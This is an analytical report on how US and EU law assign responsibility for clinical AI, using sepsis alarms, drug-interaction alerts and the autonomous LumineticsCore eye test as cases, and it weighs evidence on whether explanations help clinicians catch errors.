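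The FDA kept its position on urgent decisions. A hurried clinician has little time to review anything, and the FDA argues that automation bias grows under time pressure. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. One article is thin support for a rule covering so many products. The mammogram experiments are better evidence that automation bias affects clinicians, but they did not test whether urgency makes it worse.

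The FDA does not define "time-critical" either. In its examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can escape enforcement. It is unclear how the FDA would treat software that predicts events a week ahead.

Most of the old policy remains, so Covington does not see the new guidance as a fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger are more worried. They thought the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score without proper validation can mislead a doctor.

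### One sepsis tool, two routes

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses, and each hour of delay in treatment can cut survival by 8 per cent, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. A start-up with a model that uses hospital records to estimate which patients are developing sepsis could try to qualify for the exemption by explaining the model's output, or it could prove to the FDA that the model works.

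On the first route, the start-up shows doctors which test results raised a patient's score and describes the data behind the model. It also has to remove the alarm and the short-term prediction, because the FDA treats any sepsis alarm as a device, however well the software explains the alarm. It could then sell a reference tool that compares a patient's results with the sepsis guideline whenever a doctor opens it. Even that tool might not qualify for the exemption if the FDA considered the decision time-critical.

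On the second route, the start-up has to meet the conditions the FDA (2024) set when it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool for patients already suspected of having sepsis. It must test the model on representative patients whose data it did not use in training, and show that clinicians can use the tool safely and interpret its results correctly. It also needs a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The FDA lists overreliance on the software among the risks these measures must control.

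| | Exempt tool | Cleared alarm |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Compares results with a guideline when a doctor opens it | Watches patients continuously and alerts staff |
| Evidence the FDA reviews before sale | None | Clinical study, software tests and user tests |
| Explanation | Enough to review the advice independently | Enough to interpret the output |
| Monitoring after sale | Up to the developer and hospital | Required |
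| Final decision | Clinician | Clinician |

Bayesian Health, an American company, took the second route with an alarm that monitors all adult patients, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA (2026) summarises a study of the alarm covering 7,732 hospital visits, 233 of which involved sepsis. The software flagged 185 of the sepsis visits (79.4 per cent) within 24 hours of the start of sepsis, and raised no flag in 89.5 per cent of the other visits. Of its 1,895 flags, only 11.7 per cent were correct.

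The company's target was for the lower end of the uncertainty range to exceed 80 per cent on both measures. It missed this target for detecting sepsis, where the range was 74.2 to 84.6 per cent. The FDA cleared the device anyway on the evidence as a whole, so a company can miss its own target and still get clearance by this route. But hospitals can now read about the missed target and the false alarms before they buy.

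That information was often missing in the past. Many sepsis tools ran as general decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested one used by hundreds of American hospitals. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the tool missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

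Proving that a tool works takes time, and patients can die of sepsis while a good tool waits for clearance. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that Bayesian's review took almost 14 months. Suppose a hospital treats 300 sepsis patients a year and its doctors recognise 200 of them early. An alarm might bring forward treatment for 40 of the other 100. The exempt tool might help only 8, because doctors rarely look up sepsis in a patient they don't suspect of having it. If the exempt tool goes on sale at once and the alarm 14 months later, the alarm will catch up in total patients helped about 17 and a half months after the exempt tool's launch. A long clinical study before the review would push that date back, but the alarm would still be the better choice over several years, provided it works.

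The study behind Bayesian's clearance measured only how well the alarm detected sepsis, not whether it saved lives. MemorialCare, a Californian hospital group, told MedCity News that mortality was 3.6 percentage points lower when staff responded to the alarm. But staff chose which alarms to respond to, so those patients may have differed from the others. A randomised trial would be much better evidence.

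The last row of the table matters most for blame. The FDA requires a cleared sepsis device's label to state that its output should not be the sole basis for a diagnosis. The clinician therefore has the final say on both routes and could be a liability sink on either. But the cleared alarm comes with published error rates, the kind of information that made mock jurors more lenient. A doctor sued for dismissing a flag could point out that about eight in nine flags were wrong in the company's own study.

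### When a warning to the doctor is enough

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product about the dangers. Prescription medicines are an exception. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker meets its duty by warning the prescribing doctor, who stands between the company and the patient (Rybicki and Sacks, 2025, *Using Learned Intermediary*). A federal appeals court coined the term in 1966, and the doctrine now has support in all fifty states, according to Drug & Device Law Blog's *Learned Intermediary*.

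Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* sets out the premises of the learned intermediary rule: doctors have the knowledge to weigh a drug's risks, deal with the patient directly, and are best placed to give personal advice. Courts also want to protect the relationship between doctor and patient. Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule* quotes the Texas Supreme Court's 2012 view that the final decision on treatment rests with the doctor and the patient.

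The doctrine covers only the duty to warn the patient. A maker can still be liable if its warning to the doctor was inadequate or its product's design was defective.

Courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient, to devices as well as drugs. DarrowEverett's *What If Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Mean That Skynet Is Your Hospital's Next Electronic Health Record* cites *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a case about a surgical robot, and argues that the doctrine would suit AI because medical staff should treat AI as a tool under their control. But the Washington Supreme Court held in that case in 2017 that the maker also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. Hospitals buy most clinical AI too, so a software company that warns only doctors may not have met its duty to warn.

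The doctrine fits AI less well than it fits drugs. A doctor who reads that a drug can damage the kidneys can order a kidney test, but reading that a sepsis model is sometimes wrong doesn't help a doctor work out which patients to worry about. The exemption's fourth criterion helps because its disclosures include the kinds of patients on whom the software hasn't been tested. A developer that makes these disclosures gives doctors information they can act on, and also strengthens its own defence if a doctor is sued.

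The software cases reported so far turn mainly on other points, and they do not all favour the maker:

- In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a doctor entered instructions for a patient's care after an operation into a records system, and the hospital carried them out at the wrong time. The trial judge ruled for the software company because the patient's experts had identified no standard that the system failed to meet. In 2022 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling, according to the Drug & Device Law Blog.
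- In a case described by Holland & Knight (2018), software had recommended an appetite suppressant together with a thyroid hormone. The trial judge rejected the patient's medical expert, a cardiologist, for knowing nothing about software. The appeals court disagreed, because the question was whether the combination of drugs was safe and not how the program worked.
- In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the software licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* presents the ruling as an example of how contract terms can protect a software company.

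In the second case, a patient may be able to prove that the advice was bad without anyone explaining how the software produced it. This counts against the idea that accountability requires explanations.

American courts also disagree about whether software is a "product", which affects whether product liability applies. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most decisions have suggested that it is not, though *Lowe* leaves the question open. *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* argues that FDA regulation makes such suits possible. Clearance of the kind Bayesian received gives little protection against them, since the US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that it does not generally block claims under state law.

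A developer that seeks clearance therefore has to spend more on precautions and may also bear a larger share of the liability, so the law again favours the less tested design. But a developer with good evidence should find it easier to sell to hospitals and to defend itself.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

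Some of the AI advice came from a reasonably accurate model. The rest came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the map often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

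| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate AI | +2.9 points |
| Accurate AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased advice had lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. The explanations recovered only about two of those points, and that gain could have been chance. At the most favourable end of the uncertainty range, they recovered 7.2 points, which would still leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI. The maps were a fairly crude kind of explanation, but they gave clinicians a fair chance to notice a problem, and most clinicians did not notice it.

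Newer research also offers little evidence that heat maps help. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. The heat map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the prediction before the map, so many had probably already made up their minds, but clinicians in a hospital may well also decide before they look at the map.

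Many experiments cannot answer the safety question because of their design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored perfectly. Studies of large language models mostly measure whether the diagnosis is correct and neglect how the accompanying explanation influences doctors, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. This omission is becoming more important because these models can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one.

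The evidence is strongest for heat maps on medical images, which the exemption does not cover. A list of abnormal blood results might be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray, but that would need to be tested. Developers of exempt software could do so by deliberately including wrong advice in their usability tests.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that are true

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. An unfaithful explanation can still be persuasive, meaning that it makes people more willing to accept the advice. Suppose the start-up's sepsis model gives a patient a high score mainly because a nurse ordered an urgent blood test at 3 a.m. An explanation that listed the patient's fever and fast heartbeat would persuade most doctors, but it would be unfaithful. A faithful explanation would mention the test order, so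 the doctor could see that the model was largely repeating the nurse's suspicion.

Heat maps can fail this test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced what an image model had learned with random numbers, which made its predictions worthless. Some popular methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps could not have shown what the model had learned. They mostly traced the outlines of objects.

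Researchers often measure persuasion instead, because it is easier. The systematic review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation, which were scored on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians said they found heat maps understandable and trusted them. People can rate a false explanation highly on all of these measures.

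*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a better kind of test. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the reasons their software gave for an insulin dose, so that each patient factor appeared with the wrong degree of influence. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with scrambled reasons, they are not using the reasons to check it. The researchers used only ten cases, too few to detect anything but a large effect, but a developer could easily repeat the test with more.

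The FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion do not include a test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced its output. An unfaithful explanation is bad for safety, and it may be worse for the clinician in court. A patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor had the reasons on the screen and should have spotted the mistake, even though those reasons had little to do with how the model worked.

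### Simple models or better testing

One way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a score that adds points for age, temperature and blood pressure. Rudin (2019) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also maintains that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as hospital records mostly do.

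*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best example in favour. A readable model that predicted deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. Doctors found the danger because they could read the model. Ordinary testing would not have revealed it, since test records from the same hospitals would show the same pattern.

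Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take the opposite side in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation in many settings is a better safeguard. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work.

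The two arguments concern different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Caruana's example, experts with plenty of time found a fault before anyone used the model, whereas clinicians in the experiments with explanations missed faults while dealing with a patient. It makes sense to prefer a readable model when it is almost as accurate as the alternative, mainly for the benefit of its developers, and to rely on testing to decide whether hospitals should use it. Testing a model such as the pneumonia one has to include what happens to patients once doctors act on its advice.

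The exemption, by contrast, requires disclosure and leaves the quality of the testing to the developer. The FDA may be moving towards a different approach for generative AI, on which it sought public comment in a discussion paper announced in August (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. This would be an improvement if regulators measured how independently the software acts in practice. If doctors approve nearly everything it suggests, it acts almost independently, regardless of its label. The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* reported on the responses, and the FDA has not yet turned it into policy.

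### Drug-interaction alerts: warnings that stay because removing them is risky

When a doctor prescribes a drug that could react badly with another one the patient takes, hospital software usually interrupts with a warning. The FDA lists these alerts among its examples of exempt software. They are very easy to review because a typical alert names both drugs and describes the danger.

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of these decisions were correct, for instance because the patient had taken both drugs together for years without trouble. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of pointless warnings a day is more likely to dismiss an important one, a problem known as alert fatigue.

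Software companies have a legal reason to keep pointless alerts. Kesselheim, Cresswell and colleagues (2011) report in *Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified to Reduce "Alert Fatigue" While Still Minimizing the Risk of Litigation* that vendors sharply limit hospitals' ability to change alerts because the vendors fear being sued if someone removes a warning that would have prevented an injury.

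This fear can make patients less safe. Suppose 100 patients a year at a hospital face a serious interaction, and another 5 will be harmed by interactions that are nearly always trivial. With every alert on, doctors heed 40 per cent of the serious warnings and ignore all the trivial ones. If the hospital switches off the trivial alerts, doctors heed 70 per cent of the serious warnings.

| | All alerts | Serious alerts only |
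|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed after a doctor ignored a warning | 65 | 30 |
| Patients harmed without any warning | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 35 |

Switching off the trivial alerts prevents 30 injuries. Trivial interactions harm the same 5 patients either way, but in the second column those patients can say that the vendor removed a warning. In the first column, the vendor can show that its software warned the doctor every time. The vendor's share of the blame (s) rises as the total harm (H) falls, so a vendor that considers only its own legal risk will keep all the alerts.

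Kesselheim and colleagues think vendors exaggerate this risk. Their analysis of product liability law found that more selective warnings would not expose vendors, hospitals or doctors to a high risk of litigation. They may be right, but a vendor gains little by making its warnings more selective, because the hospital's patients get most of the benefit and the vendor would have to defend any lawsuit.

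The evidence for interrupting doctors with fewer alerts is fairly encouraging. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres. One sorted its alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other showed all alerts in the same way. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of alerts at the first centre and 10 per cent at the second. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100 and 34 per cent, but the first centre's software did not let doctors proceed with those prescriptions. The centres may also have differed in other ways, and the study counted accepted alerts, not injuries.

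Making the remaining alerts much harder to dismiss can also cause harm. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors gave up the prescription in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent among those who did not get the new alert. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

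The sepsis alarm provides more recent, tentative evidence that fewer warnings can work. The chief medical officer of MemorialCare's physician group told MedCity News that staff now receive far fewer electronic alerts, and that this is helping to restore their trust in such tools. The hospital group changed its software and working routines at the same time, so the drop in alerts may not be the main reason.

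Kesselheim and colleagues recommend stronger government regulation and international guidelines that identify the most important warnings. Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2013) instead had experts agree on 33 kinds of drug interaction that do not justify interrupting a doctor. These accounted for 36 per cent of the interaction alerts at one institution. An official list of this kind would let a vendor show that it had switched off an alert on expert advice, which would make the safer design easier to defend in court.

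## LumineticsCore: an eye test that no clinician signs

Digital Diagnostics, an Iowa company, designed its eye test LumineticsCore to work without the clinician's review that the decision support exemption requires. Clinic staff photograph the retinas of a person with diabetes, and software decides whether they need to see an eye specialist. The FDA authorised the test in April 2018, under its earlier name IDx-DR, as the first medical AI to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The company accepts responsibility for the diagnosis.

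### From photograph to referral

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and treatment works best when it starts early. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The test brings the examination to the clinic where they already go:

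1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. The operators in the trial had four hours' training and had never photographed an eye before.
2. Software on the company's servers checks the quality of the photographs. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and can try three more times.
3. Separate detectors look for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their results and decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina.
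4. The clinic gets the result during the visit. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells them to have another test in 12 months. If the software cannot give a result even with drops, the patient should also see a specialist.

A specialist therefore examines the patients whom the software flags and can catch its false alarms. Radiologists also seem to be best at catching false alarms. Nobody rechecks the patients the software clears. A primary care doctor's signature would give a patient's lawyer someone to blame, but it would add little protection, because most of these doctors are not trained to read a retina.

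### What the trial measured

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system in 2017 on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. After each site's own staff ran the test, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's result, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

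| | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Had the disease and the software flagged it (sensitivity) | 173 of 198 | 87.2% |
| Did not have it and the software cleared them (specificity) | 556 of 621 | 90.7% |
| Software could not grade the photographs | 33 of 852 | 3.9% |

The first two rates differ slightly from the raw counts because of statistical adjustments, made partly to account for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. The software missed 25 people with the disease, about 4 per cent of everyone it cleared. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced retinopathy, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

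The sensitivity target was 85 per cent, and the result was only slightly above it, with an uncertainty range of 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The statistical test only required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent. The company paid for the trial and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it, but an outside firm kept the software locked and held the results until the end.

An almost identical version had scored 97 per cent on laboratory images. The drop came partly from a stricter reference standard, since the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software analysed, and partly from having novices take the photographs. A safety case based on the laboratory score would have overstated how well the test works in a clinic.

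The FDA accepted the remaining misses because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later tests offer more chances to find it. In its review, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA also notes that patients should still have ordinary eye examinations for other diseases. But the software's errors are not random. When the company tested 24 people ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time, so a patient whom the software misses today would probably be missed again tomorrow. If it missed 13 per cent of cases at random each time, two tests would miss fewer than 2 per cent. In practice, a later test helps mainly when the disease has worsened and become easier to see, and only if the patient comes back.

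### Whether more patients reach a specialist

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to the AI test during a clinic visit or to a referral with extra education. Within six months, 100 per cent of the AI group had received an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of the others. The AI group's result is less impressive than it looks, because these patients were already in the clinic.

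The software flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them saw a specialist. In the other group, 18 patients saw one, and none of them had the disease. The two groups made about the same number of visits, but the patients who went in the AI group had a reason to go, because the software had flagged them. A retina specialist's review put the software's specificity at 79 per cent, which implies that only about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease and the rest were false alarms.

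Immediate results also seem to make adults more likely to attend follow-up appointments. In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5 per cent of patients who got an AI result immediately attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited for a human grader. A Tanzanian trial of 2,378 people found a larger difference, 35.9 per cent against 18.2 per cent, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). These results support instant AI screening in general, not LumineticsCore specifically, and they don't show whether more patients kept their sight.

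They also show that the system is weakest at getting flagged patients to a specialist. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy and all take the test. The software flags 87 of them, and if 64 per cent of those see a specialist, as in Wolf's trial, about 56 reach treatment. Raising the software's sensitivity to 100 per cent would add 8 patients, while getting every flagged patient to a specialist would add 31.

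### Who answers for a wrong result

Abràmoff has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm if the clinic used it properly and for its authorised purpose. The clinic remains responsible for proper use. If the AI only assists a clinician who can judge its output independently, he would leave liability with the clinician. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises this position. Applied to LumineticsCore, his position would divide responsibility roughly as follows.

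| What went wrong | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|
| The software cleared a patient who had retinopathy | Maker |
| The clinic tested someone under 22 or with a known diagnosis | Clinic |
| The software flagged a patient and the clinic made no referral | Clinic |
| The software gave no result and the clinic sent the patient home | Clinic |
| The patient had glaucoma, which the test does not look for | Probably not the maker, whose label warns of this |

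The second row would have applied to Wolf's trial, whose participants were all younger than the authorised age.

The company has put at least part of this into practice. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer takes on liability by contract and calls this "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* adds that the system carries malpractice and liability insurance. The contracts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they cap the company's payments or cover a clinic's legal costs. The FDA does not evaluate promises about liability, so its clearance of the system is not evidence that these terms are adequate.

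The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, supports the same division. MedTech Dive reports that the AMA's policy calls for holding developers accountable because they are "in the best position to manage issues of liability" from a system's failure or misdiagnosis. A 2026 AMA resolution reprints the policy as current. Doctors benefit from this position, but it also fits Shavell's argument for placing liability on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost, since a primary care doctor can do almost nothing to make the software more accurate.

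In June 2026, the AMA also resolved to seek laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). Little changes if this only means that a doctor must order the test, but if a doctor must supervise the diagnosis, the doctor could become a liability sink again.

Neither AMA policy nor a contract the patient never signed binds a court, so a patient could still sue the clinic, which would then have to recover the money from the company. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* lists the maker, the developer, the clinic and whoever maintains the system as natural defendants, and finds that existing legal doctrines fit such cases awkwardly. How a court would divide fault over LumineticsCore is therefore hard to predict.

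In the C + sH model, the company has volunteered for an s close to 1 when its software misses disease. It has a commercial reason to do so, since few clinics would buy a diagnosis they could not check but might have to defend. The cost may also be small. The software missed disease in about 3 of every 100 people in the trial. If, to use invented figures, one miss in 1,000 led to a $500,000 payment, liability would cost about $15 per test.

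The company's promise costs it little partly because such a claim would be hard to win. Someone who loses their sight eight years after a missed diagnosis has to prove that earlier treatment would have saved it, and the company can ask why they skipped later tests. Because the disease progresses slowly, a missed diagnosis is less dangerous, but the promise also costs the company less. The promise is also worth little if the company is insolvent when the patient sues and its insurance does not cover the claim.

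### Updating a test without losing track of it

The software does not learn from new patients while it is in use. The 2018 authorisation required the company to write a protocol specifying which changes would be large enough to need a new FDA submission. The company has since made two such submissions.

| Year | Main change | Evidence for the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Original version | Trial of 900 people |
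| 2021 | On-screen instructions, training mode, images kept at the clinic | Software and usability tests |
| 2022 | New software to judge photograph quality | Photographs from the original trial, and usability tests |

The company tested the 2022 version, described in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, by running it on stored photographs of 850 trial participants. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed. Stored data is a much better test here than for self-driving cars, because a retina does not react to the software.

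The clinic's staff, however, had retaken photographs until the old software accepted them, which probably favoured the old version when the two were compared on the final photographs. The new version could grade more patients from their first photographs (64.9 per cent, up from 62.7) but fewer from their final ones (95.2 per cent, down from 96.4). Stored images also become a weaker test each time a company uses them, because it can tune its software to the same patients. They can't be used to test the software with a new camera either. The company ran a fresh study at eight clinics in 2023 for a version that works with a handheld camera, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

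*K213037 IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA took 269 days to clear the 2022 update. That is a long wait for an update that fixes a dangerous fault. Suppose clinics run 100,000 tests a year, a fifth of the patients have retinopathy, and a fix would raise sensitivity by three percentage points. Waiting 269 days for the fix would lead to about 440 more missed cases than releasing it immediately. Waiting 29 days, the median that Innolitics found in spring 2026 for a shorter type of submission, would lead to about 50. But a bad update released quickly could do as much harm as a good one prevents.

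A change plan approved in advance is a promising compromise. The maker specifies the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and can then release those changes without a new submission. The plan might still not cover the fix for an unexpected fault. LumineticsCore's 2022 clearance doesn't include such a plan. On 2 July 2026, the FDA cleared iPredict-DR, a rival eye test, also without a plan. The same day, it cleared Koios DS, which helps doctors assess lesions that may be cancer, with a plan.

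Faster updates make it more important to record which version produced each result. A court needs to know whether the version that cleared a patient was the one the FDA had reviewed, and whether it had a defect that a later version fixed. Engineers need the same record to find everyone a faulty version cleared and call them back. Because the disease progresses slowly, calling them back could still save people's sight. The software runs on the company's servers, so without this record a clinic might not notice that it had changed.

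LumineticsCore has logged each transaction since 2018, and the 2022 update let clinics see the version number. Clinics can also keep their own copies of the photographs, whereas only Tesla could read the crash data in Benavides. But an independent expert would still need the company's old software to reproduce a result. A regulator could require makers to keep every released version working, which would help both courts and engineers without delaying a fix.

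### How far other systems could follow

Other companies have repeated the approach. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorisations in this class, from four makers. iPredict-DR, the most recent, had a sensitivity of 85.6 per cent and a specificity of 91.8 per cent in a trial of 886 people, according to Innolitics. The FDA's conditions for the first test became the standard for rival tests, so copying the design did not exempt later makers from providing clinical evidence.

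This would be much harder to repeat with most of the systems in the earlier cases. LumineticsCore tests for one disease, using one type of camera, and has three possible outputs. Experts can establish the right answer for each patient, so a trial of 900 people gives a useful estimate of the error rate. A car must handle far more kinds of situations, and its fatal errors are much rarer. A sepsis alarm has a narrower task, but a patient it misses may die within days, long before a yearly retest.

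Carmakers accepted liability for eyes-off driving systems that were too limited to sell well, but a narrow eye test is still worth buying because it replaces an appointment that many patients never attend. The other products best suited to maker liability are therefore screening tests for slow diseases, where experts agree on the diagnosis and patients now go untested. An AI that gives open-ended medical advice doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions, and a maker that accepted liability for all its answers would struggle to estimate the cost.

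## European law asks for logs, oversight and compensation at once

Digital Diagnostics chose to accept liability for its eye test, but from 9 December 2026 a new European directive will make software companies liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. A separate law, the AI Act, will require makers of high-risk systems to log what those systems do and let people oversee them. The AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, but an injured person's claim for compensation under the directive will often depend on records that the Act makes companies keep.

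### What the AI Act requires

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Cars are mostly outside the duties below because separate vehicle rules govern them. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

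| Duty | Who has it | What it involves | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Maker | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Mainly prevention, some tracing |
| Information (Article 13) | Maker | Instructions on accuracy, known risks, oversight and reading the logs | Prevention |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Maker | People can understand, override and stop the system | Prevention |
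| Safe use (Article 26) | Hospital | Competent overseers, monitoring, incident reports, stored logs | Both |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Hospital | An affected person can learn what part the AI played in a decision | Tracing responsibility |

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the logging duty, lists three purposes for logs: identifying dangerous situations or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. It does not list compensation as a purpose. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European standards body CEN, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system was working in enough detail for an authority or the maker to check it, but does not mention the injured person.

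*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified each match, and Article 14 normally requires two. The maker of a triage system must decide for itself which events are relevant, so its log might not record who approved a rating.

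The European Commission's *Article 14* makes safety the stated purpose of oversight, which must "aim to prevent or minimise the risks". Overseers must be able to reverse an output or bring the system to a safe halt. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though the mammogram experiments suggest that awareness alone will not help much. The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch and does not make them liable for the ones they miss.

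The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. This helps a hospital use the system safely. It also creates a record of what the hospital knew, which the maker could use to shift blame to the hospital after an accident.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give overseers the training, authority and support they need. A hospital that deploys an AI system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the maker and then the authorities.

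The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* applies only to Annex III systems, so it covers emergency triage but not a mammogram reader that is high-risk only as a medical device. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not the model's inner workings. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. They come too late to prevent the decision, but a successful challenge might expose a fault that affects others.

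### Which duties apply now

Almost none of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

The right to an explanation was not among the postponed duties, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. For these reasons, a patient who asked for an explanation today could expect the hospital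 to contest the request.

The exemption also covers later copies of the same design. A maker that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without adding logs. The maker then has a reason to avoid any safety improvement large enough to count as a significant change, because that would bring in all the duties at once.

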